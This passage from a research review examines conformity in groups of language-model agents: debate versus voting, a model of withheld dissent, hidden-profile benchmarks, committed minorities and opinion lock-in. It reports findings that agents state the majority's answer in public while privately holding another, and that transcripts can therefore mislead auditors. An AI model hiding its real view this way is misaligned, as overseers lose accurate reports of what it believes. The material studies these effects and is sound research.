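Differences in the prompts explain the split at least as well. Ghaffarizadeh's agents had something to lose by disagreeing, and YS's were instructed to fit in. Neither was true of Huang's agents, so they had no obvious reason to hide a disagreement. YS also wrote its agents' private views into a prompt that stayed in place throughout, whereas Huang's agents had to recall a fact while reading the same wrong answer round after round. Repetition may weaken a private view. In the one model that Ni and Zou followed for three rounds, the premise score of agents that yielded every time fell from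 0.86 to 0.54.

Differences in scoring add to the contrast. Huang's agents with the right private answer failed to reject the false claim in 38.1% of their turns. YS's rule would count nearly all of those turns as conforming, though the agents endorsed the claim in only 2.3%. No experiment here compares a majority with a minority using the same questions, prompts and scoring. Until one does, the safer conclusion is that agents withhold their view when disagreeing has negative consequences, and tend to change their private answer when other agents keep asserting a factual claim.

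### Auditing a discussion by its transcript

Someone who judges a group of agents by its transcript can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much they agree. If the agents' roles discourage disagreement, the transcript will show more agreement than the agents give in private. If a few participants keep pushing a false claim, the transcript may show a mix of doubt and questions while most of the group already gives the false answer in private. In Huang and colleagues' study, the chats revealed the false answer in only about a third of the turns in which an agent privately held it.

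A private vote at the end would identify agents that yielded only in public, but it would not correct for agents that had come to accept the falsehood, and 60.5% of the ordinary agents would have voted for it. An auditor also needs to ask each agent for its answer privately, before the discussion and after every round. The early rounds are the most useful, because about 80% of the eventual change had happened by the fourth. It also helps to ask separately what the agent thinks and what the group concluded. In 13.7% of cases, Huang's agents said that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one as their own. Reading a model's internal numbers requires access to its weights, and finding no trace of dissent there would not mean that the agent agreed, as Ni and Zou's control with the coordinator showed.

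## When discussion corrects a wrong majority and when it entrenches one

Yielding rates alone aren't enough to tell whether discussion helps a group, so researchers compare discussion with a procedure that takes less computation, a majority vote on the answers agents give before reading anyone else's.

When agents err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote is hard to improve on because their errors tend to cancel. If five independent agents are each right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 32% of the time. Discussion can help most in cases like this, because the vote will usually be wrong and a correct minority might still persuade the others.

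Agents lose their independence when they discuss a question, though copies of one model have little independence even before discussion. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that voting can systematically lock in wrong answers when models' errors are highly correlated.

### Why debate may change nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tried to separate the benefit of debate from the benefit of voting. They gave seven sets of questions to groups of five copies of a small open model. The groups either voted immediately or debated for two to five rounds and then voted. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, the best form of debate 73.8% and the immediate vote 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate did better than the immediate vote on some sets, such as common-sense questions with Qwen. But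 on simple arithmetic, Qwen's immediate vote was right 99% of the time, while groups whose members read all the other answers fell to 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after five.

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model of an agent's belief that resembles drawing balls from an urn. If the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for the wrong one, the agent gives the right answer 60% of the time. In each round it reads five answers, including its own, and adds one ball for each. If the other agents are also right 60% of the time, it adds three right balls and two wrong ones on average, so nine of the 15 balls are right, which is still 60%. Five right answers would raise the figure to 73% and five wrong ones would lower it to 40%, but the average stays at 60%, which is why mathematicians would call this process a *martingale*.

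The theorem assumes that each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads. The urn also gives every answer one ball, however good the argument behind it. The second assumption matters more because people who expect debate to work expect good arguments to count for more than bad ones. The theorem can explain why debate didn't help in these experiments, where the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, but it can't show that arguments never help.

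Choi and colleagues also tried stopping agents from changing an answer once it was right. Accuracy rose well above the vote's, but this method requires knowing the answer in advance. Their practical versions let agents keep an answer that matched the majority, or made them adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. These raised the accuracy of debate with Qwen to roughly 75%, still slightly below the immediate vote. Both strengthen the majority, so they can't help a minority that is right.

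Other researchers have identified conditions under which debate should do better than the urn model predicts. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs drift towards the truth if agents give more weight to confident peers and confident agents are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves a similar result for agents whose training makes them better at criticising what they read. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a theorem by Hu and colleagues in which debate can beat voting if the right answer is among the initial ones and certain other conditions hold.

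The effect of debate also depends on the model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B behaved much like the urn, while the newer Qwen3-4B beat the vote in every round under the same procedure. Debate also helped more when the right answer was among the first proposals but the vote had missed it.

### A lopsided result against deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reported that deliberation lost by a much larger margin. Five small, now outdated models each drafted answers to 270 questions, and the researchers repeated the whole test three times. In the baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the five drafts and picked the best. The deliberation procedures picked a draft by ranking, by scoring against a list of criteria, or by a debate in which a separate agent defended each draft. The baseline won 82.5% of the time, debate 13.8%, ranking 3.2% and scoring 0.6%. The debate used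 about two and a half times as much text as the baseline.

GPT-4o also judged the final contest, so it was often comparing its own earlier choice with a rival. A second judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with 78.1% of the baseline's wins, so any preference GPT-4o had for its own choices probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The four win rates add up to about 100%, so they look like shares of the questions rather than results of separate two-way contests.

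A more basic limitation is that the agents only chose among finished drafts and never revised an answer. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about whether a minority can persuade a wrong majority, though it is good evidence against elaborate ways of selecting a response.

### How withheld dissent can trap a group

Mansuri and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why some groups recover from a wrong majority and others don't. It has two possible answers, one of them right. Every agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, and the others see only the statement. Each round works as follows:

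1. An agent looks at the statements of at least three others and finds the majority among them. If the majority agrees with its belief, it states that belief.
2. If the majority disagrees, the agent states the majority's answer with probability c, the *withholding rate*. Otherwise it states its own.
3. An agent that has withheld its belief adopts the majority's answer privately with probability a, the *internalisation rate*.
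4. An agent that has stated its own belief may reconsider. The probability is ρ times the share of visible statements that disagree with it. Reconsidering leads it to the right answer with probability r.

Suppose a is 0.5, ρ is 1, r is 0.8 and c is 0.4, and 100 agents are right in a very large group where nearly everyone else is wrong. Forty of the 100 withhold their belief, and 20 of those come to believe the wrong answer. The other 60 speak up, but they all reconsider because everyone they hear disagrees, and 12 of them end up wrong.

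The 60 statements also reach agents that are wrong. Each statement is a small part of what several agents see, so it has a small effect on each of them, and these effects add up to one reconsideration per statement. So 60 wrong agents reconsider, and 48 of them reach the right answer. The minority has grown from 100 to 116 (100 − 20 − 12 + 48).

In general, a small correct minority multiplies in each round by:

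c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − ρ(1 − r)) + (1 − c)ρr

The first term covers agents that withhold the right answer but still believe it, the second covers agents that speak up and stay right, and the third covers new converts. The sum simplifies to:

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ, where γ = ρ(2r − 1)

Here γ is the *net correction rate*, the rate at which reconsidering moves agents towards the right answer minus the rate at which it moves them away. The minority grows if (1 − c)γ is larger than ca, which means that c must be below a critical value:

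c* = γ / (γ + a)

In the example, γ is 0.6 and c* is about 0.55. When c is 0.4, the factor is 1.16, as in the count above. When c is 0.7, the factor is 0.83 and the right answer dies out. Both factors include converts immediately, whereas agents in the full model respond to the previous round's statements. This delay lowers the first factor to about 1.11 per round and raises the second to about 0.87, but it doesn't change the threshold.

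If agents withhold disagreement but never internalise the majority's answer, a is zero and c* is 1. The right answer then survives in private and can spread as long as some agents speak up. If reconsidering is no better than guessing, γ is zero or negative, and even complete honesty can't correct the group. Above c*, a group can still reach the right answer if enough members start with it. This kind of tipping point also appears in much larger populations.

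### Testing the threshold on nine models

To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues put five copies of a language model on a hiring panel with a hidden profile. All five received a briefing with three findings in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. An ordinary panellist also had two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so its evidence favoured the weaker candidate four to three. An informed panellist had four private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so its evidence favoured the stronger candidate five to four. The researchers varied the number of informed panellists from zero to three to control how many started out favouring the stronger candidate. In each of three rounds of discussion, a panellist published a recommendation and could reveal one of its private findings.

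Some panels were told to answer honestly, in an instruction that included the sentence "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." Others received no instruction. A third set was told that the team valued agreement, that contradicting the group was costly, and that their evaluation depended partly on cohesion. Panels withheld least with the honesty instruction and most with the cohesion instruction. The further a panel's withholding rate was above its own c*, the less it gained over an immediate vote. Across this task and three others, changing the instruction affected withholding about as much as changing the task did.

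The honesty instruction was not enough for models that reason before answering. They withheld less than other models but stayed above the threshold c* under all three instructions, because they readily internalised the majority's answer, which lowers c*. When the researchers switched reasoning off in six models, or down to the lowest available setting, the gain from discussion rose in all six. Internalisation fell or stayed the same and net correction rose, while withholding showed no consistent change. An agent that still privately has the right answer can bring it up in the next round, but it can't do so once its reasoning has led it to adopt the majority's answer.

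Reasoning models also tended to reveal findings that supported their own choice, so the panel often lacked the evidence it needed. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, used the shared evidence less well but revealed more of the decisive findings, and it gained more from discussion.

Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning roughly halved yielding, but their models had already answered each question correctly on their own. Here, careful reasoning from an ordinary panellist's evidence led to the wrong candidate, so the two findings need not conflict.

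Mansuri and colleagues then controlled the public statements of four models to test whether withholding itself reduced the gain. When software replaced each statement with the visible majority's answer, which sets c to 1, the gain almost disappeared. When it published each agent's private answer, which sets c to 0, only GPT-4o-mini gained more than before. GPT-5.6 Luna, Ling 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash already gave the same answers in public and in private, so they had no hidden dissent to reveal. Encouraging such models to speak honestly will probably achieve little unless something else in the prompt gives them a reason to hide disagreement.

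The threshold ranks groups better than it explains how their answers change. The expected pattern also appeared on HiddenBench, a set of hidden-profile tasks, and on a set of medical diagnoses. The pattern was unclear on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several documents. Net correction there was always negative, which should have ruled out recovery, but discussion still helped a little.

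The model also underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. Groups recovered when private clues reached everyone, but the model includes only answers, not the facts behind them. When the researchers shuffled the dissent in their records as a check, they found that reconsidering grew in proportion to dissent in only a minority of settings.

The measured withholding rate can also include honest changes of mind. It counts every round in which an agent states the majority's answer after privately giving the other answer in the previous round, even if new evidence has just persuaded it.

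### Whether the right answer is more persuasive

A correct minority can grow only if members who reconsider tend to move toward the truth, which is not guaranteed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with panels of three or seven AI judges. Each judge read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about a scientific or technological claim, picked a side, and then discussed the claim with the other judges. The prompts gave some judges a true belief about the general topic and others a false one.

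In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, even though they were more confident on average than minority judges who had the wrong answer, who switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges that mixed different models. There, minority judges abandoned the right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In mixed panels of three, the reversal was too small to be statistically reliable. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different persona, so the mix of models may not be the only cause of the benefit.

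Requiring consensus made panels of three copies of the same model less accurate. Minority judges changed their answer 53.8% of the time when the panel had to agree, compared with 25.1% when it didn't. Under the consensus requirement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because accuracy in panels where most judges had the right answer fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

Carro and colleagues also tested groups of two to four people. Reading the AI debate seemed to help, though the gain was not statistically reliable in these groups. Discussing it afterwards left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2% compared with 63.0%.

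### When the deciding facts stay unspoken

In a hidden profile task, the group may never hear the facts that would justify dissent. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must choose whether to shelter at a bridge, a tunnel or a hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. They must combine these facts to rule out the bridge and the tunnel and choose the hill.

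Across 15 models, agents answered correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion. People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. On the same tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts.

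Li and colleagues then changed the procedure on 18 tasks to find out where the discussion broke down.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and objections before deciding | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Agents reveal all their facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, but they failed to bring them up. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy to only 46.7% on the three original tasks, which was less effective than forcing them to share. Longer discussions didn't help either. Accuracy on those tasks was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20.

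The third procedure in the table is the most useful in practice because it doesn't require agents to disclose everything. For two rounds, each agent must give one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty.

Assigning one agent to dissent had mixed results. When one of four GPT-4.1 agents was told to be adversarial, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same change cut accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. These figures appear to come from only three tasks, on which Gemini already did unusually well, but they are a good reason to test a designated dissenter before relying on one.

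Newer models still have this problem. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right on 43.1% of HiddenBench tasks when its agents spoke in a fixed order, compared with 95.4% when each agent had all the facts. The paper adds a controller that decides before each turn what to ask and which agent should answer. Requests to challenge the leading answer, or to explain a disagreement, go to the agent whose belief is furthest from the group's. Requests for new facts go to the agent that has spoken least.

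Average accuracy across 12 models was 83% with a controller that followed simple fixed rules and 26% with the fixed speaking order. Judging by the scores, Babu and colleagues seem to have tested the controller on 45 of the 65 tasks, so the comparison is not exact, but the missing tasks could hardly explain so large a gap.

HiddenBench favours procedures like these because its private facts are nearly always the useful ones. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, found that Qwen2.5-7B was right 91.3% of the time when given only HiddenBench's private facts and 5.6% of the time when given only the shared ones. They then built 480 tasks in which the misleading facts could also be private. In these tasks, when a short memory of the discussion kept the rarest facts first, the final decision was no more accurate on average than when it kept facts at random. Groups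 should still hear a fact that only one member knows, but they shouldn't assume it is right because it is rare.

Imel and colleagues also found that a model gave a fact more weight when a label showed that many agents held it. In tasks arranged like a classic hidden profile, removing or shuffling these labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. So the deciding fact may count for less when only one agent holds it, even after that agent has mentioned it.

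### An AI facilitator for human groups

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tried to solve the same problem among people. They asked 138 groups of three to discuss three job candidates by text chat and choose the best one. In two thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator followed the chat and could summarise it, encourage a quiet member, or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. It did not know which candidate was best. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others to each member privately.

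All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with either kind of facilitator, compared with 32.6% of the groups without one. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators mentioned an average of 1.9, which was not reliably different from 1.7.

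Some of the improvement may be extra agreement rather than better judgement, because a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to finish unanimous. Even with a facilitator, groups never mentioned most of the deciding facts. Imel and colleagues cite an earlier study by Alsobay and colleagues in which an AI facilitator increased sharing without improving the final decision.

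### Questions with no answer key

Mansuri and colleagues use a model that allows only two answers. They argue that this is the hardest case for a correct minority, because every mistaken agent supports the same wrong answer. With more options, the mistaken agents may split among different wrong answers, and their disagreement can prompt some of them to reconsider.

A bigger restriction is that net correction requires a known right answer. It compares moves towards the truth with moves away from it, so researchers can't calculate it for a dispute over whether old and young patients should have equal claims to a kidney. They could still measure how often agents withhold and internalise, subject to the usual doubts about private answers, but they couldn't say whether a growing minority was an improvement.

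In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) propose judging such debates by how the agents reach their conclusion. They score how far agents change position with good reasons, whether agents move towards each other's positions, how evenly influence is spread, and whether agreement comes gradually. On questions with known answers, better scores were associated with correct outcomes, and the scores were most informative when a group had overturned a wrong majority. However, the first score rises when agents change position, so a dissenter who is right from the start and never changes position lowers it.

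## How large groups of agents settle disagreements, and who moves them

When a question has no correct answer, researchers can measure whether a group of agents ends up agreeing, which position it settles on, and whose position that was. Most of these experiments use 24 to 50 agents, and several borrow their mathematics from the physics of magnets, in which many atoms come to point the same way because each responds to the others.

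### How an agent responds to a majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave 50 copies of a model a choice between two opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it the current opinions of the other 49 and asked which it wanted to support. The agents gave no reasons, had no memory and didn't see their own last choice.

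The state of the whole population is a single number, m: supporters of opinion A minus supporters of opinion B, divided by the size of the population. It is 1 when everyone supports A, 0 when the group is evenly split and −1 when everyone supports B. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent chose A at different values of m, for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Almost all the results fitted the same S-shaped curve:

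P(agent chooses A) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero. β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and when β = 0 the agent chooses at random. h is the model's own leaning. Because the formula adds h to m, a leaning of 0.1 towards A has the same effect as moving another 5% of the population from B to A.

The curve also determines where the population settles. An agent's choice counts as +1 for A and −1 for B, so its average is 2P − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. If this is larger than m, A gains support, and if it is smaller, A loses support. The population stops moving when the two are equal:

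m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Suppose the model has no leaning, so h is 0. With β = 0.8, the only solution is an even split. A lead of 0.10 for A produces an average choice of tanh(0.08), or about 0.08, so the lead shrinks. With β = 1.5, the same lead produces an average of about 0.15, so it grows until m reaches 0.86, with 93% of agents supporting A. A small lead for B would have grown to −0.86 instead. An even split still solves the equation, but any small lead upsets it. Small leads begin to grow once β exceeds 1, because tanh(x) is nearly equal to x when x is small.

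### How a population gets stuck with an opinion it leans against

If the model leans slightly towards A, with h = 0.1 and β = 1.5, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 57% of the time. A population that starts evenly split moves to the solution at 0.91, where about 95% support A. But the equation also has solutions at −0.32 and −0.75, and the first of these is the dividing line between the two outcomes. If more than about 66% of the agents start with B, the population moves to −0.75, where 88% support B, and stays there. Each agent leans towards A but sees a large majority for B and follows it, which preserves the majority for the next agent.

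This can happen only if β is above 1 and the leaning is weaker than a critical value:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × arctanh(√(1 − 1/β))

For β = 1.5, the critical value is about 0.14. With a stronger leaning, the population returns to A from any starting point.

Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents got stuck in this way when choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When the agents started evenly split, they always moved to self-identification. When 70% started with biological sex, some runs ended at each position, and when 90% did, nearly every run stayed there. Groups of the same model always ended up supporting renewable energy, however few agents supported it at first. Llama 3.1 8B groups always moved to self-identification, so the result depends on both the model and the question.

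According to the fitted curves, lock-in was possible for more than 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues then started populations with 95% of agents holding the opinion the model leaned against, and the critical value correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that recovered. Changing the wording of the prompt kept the shape of the curve but could move a pair across the critical value.

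They call this state "collective misalignment". The term is too strong, because it means only that the group supports the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start. The pairs of options include cats and dogs, and on a political question the model's leaning may be no better than the view that replaced it.

Within each of the three model families they compared, the larger model usually followed the majority more closely, though the difference was large only in Qwen 2.5. Hussain and Nielbo found that more accurate models yielded less, perhaps because their questions had right answers that a capable model could work out for itself. De Marzo's agents had only their own leaning and a list of other agents' opinions. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* applies a similar model from physics to agents that debate, and finds that small individual biases can grow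 into a shared one in investment recommendations and AI-based judging.

### Conventions that favour one option

Agents can also settle on a shared choice without seeing the whole group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested this with a naming game. The software repeatedly paired two of 24 agents at random, and each picked a name from a list of letters. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, but nobody told it that it belonged to a larger population. With all four models tested, the agents still converged on one name, usually within 15 rounds.

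When the only names were Q and M, all 40 populations of Llama-3.1-70B agents settled on M, even though agents with no memory chose it 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The bias that produced this result appeared at the third choice. After two failed matches, agents that had played M and then Q chose M 84.8% of the time, while agents that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Across all the likely histories, M made up 56.3% of third choices, and agents that met M more often then used it more often.

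Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias among individually unbiased agents, but it would be more accurate to say that each agent had a bias that a test of its first answer couldn't detect. Preference training can't be the whole cause, because they also found such a bias in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose populations chose M in 26 of 40 runs. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

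### How many committed agents it takes

A *committed minority* is a few participants who never change their position. Ashery and colleagues started populations in which every agent already used the same name, then added agents that always used the other name. They looked for the smallest number of these agents that would convert everyone else.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M, the favoured name | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
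|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama-3.1-70B populations abandoned the name Q without any committed agents, while overturning M in Llama-2-70B populations took a committed majority. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%, but the models' thresholds vary too much for a single figure to be useful. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because Llama-3-70B agents had a shorter memory and a different time limit. Agents earned points for matching, so switching names was often sensible, and choosing a name was more like choosing which side of the road to drive on than settling a dispute over fairness.

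De Marzo and colleagues found the same asymmetry without any points at stake. They derived how many stubborn agents make the old majority unstable. For the example above, with β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, their formula gives two stubborn agents per 50 ordinary ones to move a population from B to A, and ten per 50 to move it from A to B.

De Marzo and colleagues also tested what happens when the stubborn agents leave. When 35 of them joined 50 Gemma agents and kept repeating their choice of biological sex classification, the population switched to that choice and did not switch back after they left. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The ordinary agents had no memory in either case, so any effect could last only through the opinions they showed one another. De Marzo and colleagues add that a minority could seem larger than it is by posting more often, though they didn't test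 this.

In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, 50 agents running Llama 3.2 held opinions from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and could write justifications. Up to ten agents always held +2. The others started between −1 and +1 and could move one step in each of ten rounds.

| Topic | Average shift with no committed agents | With two | With ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.49 |
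| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.89 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.91 |
| Climate action | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.92 |

A standard model, in which agents average their neighbours' opinions with their own first opinion, predicted a shift of only 0.47 with ten committed agents, though that figure depends on how stubborn the researchers assumed ordinary agents to be. The committed agents always argued for +2, and on three of the four topics the other agents tended to drift in that direction, towards agreement, even when nobody was pushing them. It is therefore unclear from this study whether ten agents arguing for −2 would have done as well.

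### Stronger models have more influence

Real systems often combine an expensive model with cheaper ones. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put eight agents from each of three models, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, into one population. Each model had its own meaningless five-letter label, and every agent started with 20 copies of its model's label in memory. In each interaction, one agent said a label and another stored it in place of its oldest memory. The agents were offered no reward and were not asked to agree.

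In all seven model families, the population most often settled on the strongest model's label, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest's. Populations of two models also favored the stronger one, settling on GPT-5's label over GPT-5 mini's in 67% of trials and Opus 5's over Haiku 4.5's in 81%, where chance would give 50%. When three models of nearly equal size came from different families, the population settled on their labels in 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, which is too close to chance to tell which model had the most influence.

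Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to how strongly a model exaggerates the majority in its own memory. If a label fills a share s of an agent's memory and there are two labels, they give the chance that the agent says it as:

s + w × s(1 − s)(2s − 1)

Here w is the model's *assertion strength*. If 60% of an agent's memory is one label, the agent says that label 60% of the time when w is 0, 72% when w is 2.52 (the smallest Gemma 4 model) and 77% when w is 3.44 (the largest). The larger model therefore keeps repeating its own label while others' labels slowly fill its memory, and the smaller models, which speak less consistently, switch labels first.

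This would also explain why larger models can be both more influential and more conformist. An agent that amplifies whatever majority it sees will defend its own label when that label fills its memory, and will follow other agents when their opinions fill the prompt. However, the researchers estimated w from the same runs that w is meant to explain, and for the commercial models their method couldn't separate the large model from the medium one. The weakest model also won 7% to 9% of trials in the open families, which their theory doesn't explain well.

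When agents exchange arguments, a stronger model may also win by arguing better. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, staged debates on five topics, including basic income and the death penalty. After each of three turns, a neutral agent running GPT-4o picked the most persuasive debater. When one debater using a larger model faced two using a smaller one, the neutral agent picked the larger model in 66% of turns if that model was arguing for the proposal and 58% if it was arguing against, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random.

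The same calculation weakens the study's other finding, that neutral agents follow the majority. When the models were equally strong, the side with two debaters won between 58% and 72% of turns, and picking a speaker at random would give that side 67%. The models are also old, and the "large" ones include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Sonnet. The neutral agents were told to choose the most persuasive speaker, so their choices may not show what they would conclude for themselves.

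### What agents can see of the group

The spiral of silence theory holds that people with minority views keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes the majority look larger and silences more people. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, looked for the same pattern in models, which have no obvious reason to fear isolation. They varied whether agents saw the history of earlier opinions and whether they had a persona. When agents had both, the majority came to dominate strongly. History alone anchored agents to what others had already said. Personas alone produced varied opinions with no trend, so the spiral needed a visible record of earlier answers. The term "spiral of silence" may overstate the finding, because a group that converges on the majority's answer looks the same whether its minority has gone quiet or been persuaded.

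A minority may last longer if its members mostly see one another. Suppose 20% of a population supports B, with β = 1.5 and no leaning. An agent that sees everyone chooses B 14% of the time, but an agent that sees a group in which 80% support B chooses it 86% of the time.

*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026; first released as *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates*) tested this kind of separation. Agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after its owner has replaced every part, and rated their agreement from 0 to 6. In each exchange, an agent could accept its opponent's argument and move one step closer, reject it and move one step away, or ignore it. The researchers varied *homophily*, agents' tendency to be linked to others who share their view, and the split of starting opinions, from 50–50 to 90–10.

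Low homophily helped the population converge because agents met more opponents. High homophily could preserve separate opinions. The effect of an uneven initial split of opinion depended on the network and on which of two models the agents used. Telling agents what their neighbours thought also changed the results. Separation can therefore keep a minority view alive, but it does so by reducing the number of opponents who hear it, which is a drawback for deliberation.

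Other network studies also show that agreement in one part of a group is weak evidence of agreement in the rest. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) distinguishes real consensus from a state in which neighbours agree but the panel as a whole does not. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) found that agents usually reached consensus, but not on the position predicted by weighting each agent's opinion by its centrality in the network, which suggests that a central position is not a reliable source of influence.

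### Agents that hold out

Some agents resist much larger majorities than the tanh curve with no leaning would suggest. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) reminded agents of their previous yes-or-no answer and told them what share of their peers had answered the opposite. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini could change when only a minority disagreed. Both models' thresholds also depended on whether the agent was switching from yes to no or from no to yes.

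A 70% threshold can preserve a disagreement. If a group divides 60 to 40, members of the minority see about 60% of their peers disagreeing, which isn't enough to change their minds, and members of the majority see even less opposition. De Marzo's agents couldn't keep to their positions like this because the prompt never told them what they had said before. Ni and Zou similarly found that hiding an agent's first answer on factual questions made Qwen3.5-4B yield far more often.

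How far agents drift from the stance in their assigned persona depends on the model, according to *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which compared six models under matched conditions. An agent that keeps its stance in a short test might also lose it in a long conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a score for how far each turn agreed with the one before rose from 0.279 in the opening turns to 0.688 by turns 18 to 20, while rebuttal fell from 0.157 to 0.061.

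### Which minorities prevail

A minority has the best chance of winning over the rest when its members never change position and the model already leans their way. Persistence alone can fail, as it did for the 225 stubborn agents arguing against renewable energy, and so can the model's leaning, because a large enough majority can hold a population on the other side. Greater capability helps when the gap between models is wide, but it can't help a minority in a population of identical copies, which many multi-agent systems use. None of the experiments covered here tests a few weak agents that never change position against stronger agents that can.

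A minority is most likely to disappear when it is made up of ordinary agents that read the whole group's opinions, update in response and hold a view the model leans against. An agent speaking for older patients in the kidney dispute could easily be in that position. A designer could at least keep its objection voiced by instructing it to maintain the objection to the end. But the same instruction would work equally well for someone pushing the group towards a view with no merit, since none of these three advantages depends on the quality of the minority's reasons.

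## What happens to facts and uncertainty as agents talk

A group can reach the same position whether or not it uses the relevant facts, so counting opinions doesn't show whether it did. Some researchers therefore record which facts agents still mention in each round and how sure the agents are.

### Tracking each fact

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, built a procedure called DelibTrace to do this. One of their cases comes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The poster has booked a trip abroad with a boyfriend whose passport expired long ago. After reminding him several times, the poster plans to say nothing more and to travel alone if he can't go. The agents must decide whether the poster is wrong.

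DelibTrace works as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits the background into *atomic facts*, short statements that each hold one checkable piece of information, such as what the trip cost. On average, it keeps about 12 for a forum case and 16 for an issue taken from a news article.
2. It labels a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how people interpret or judge the issue.
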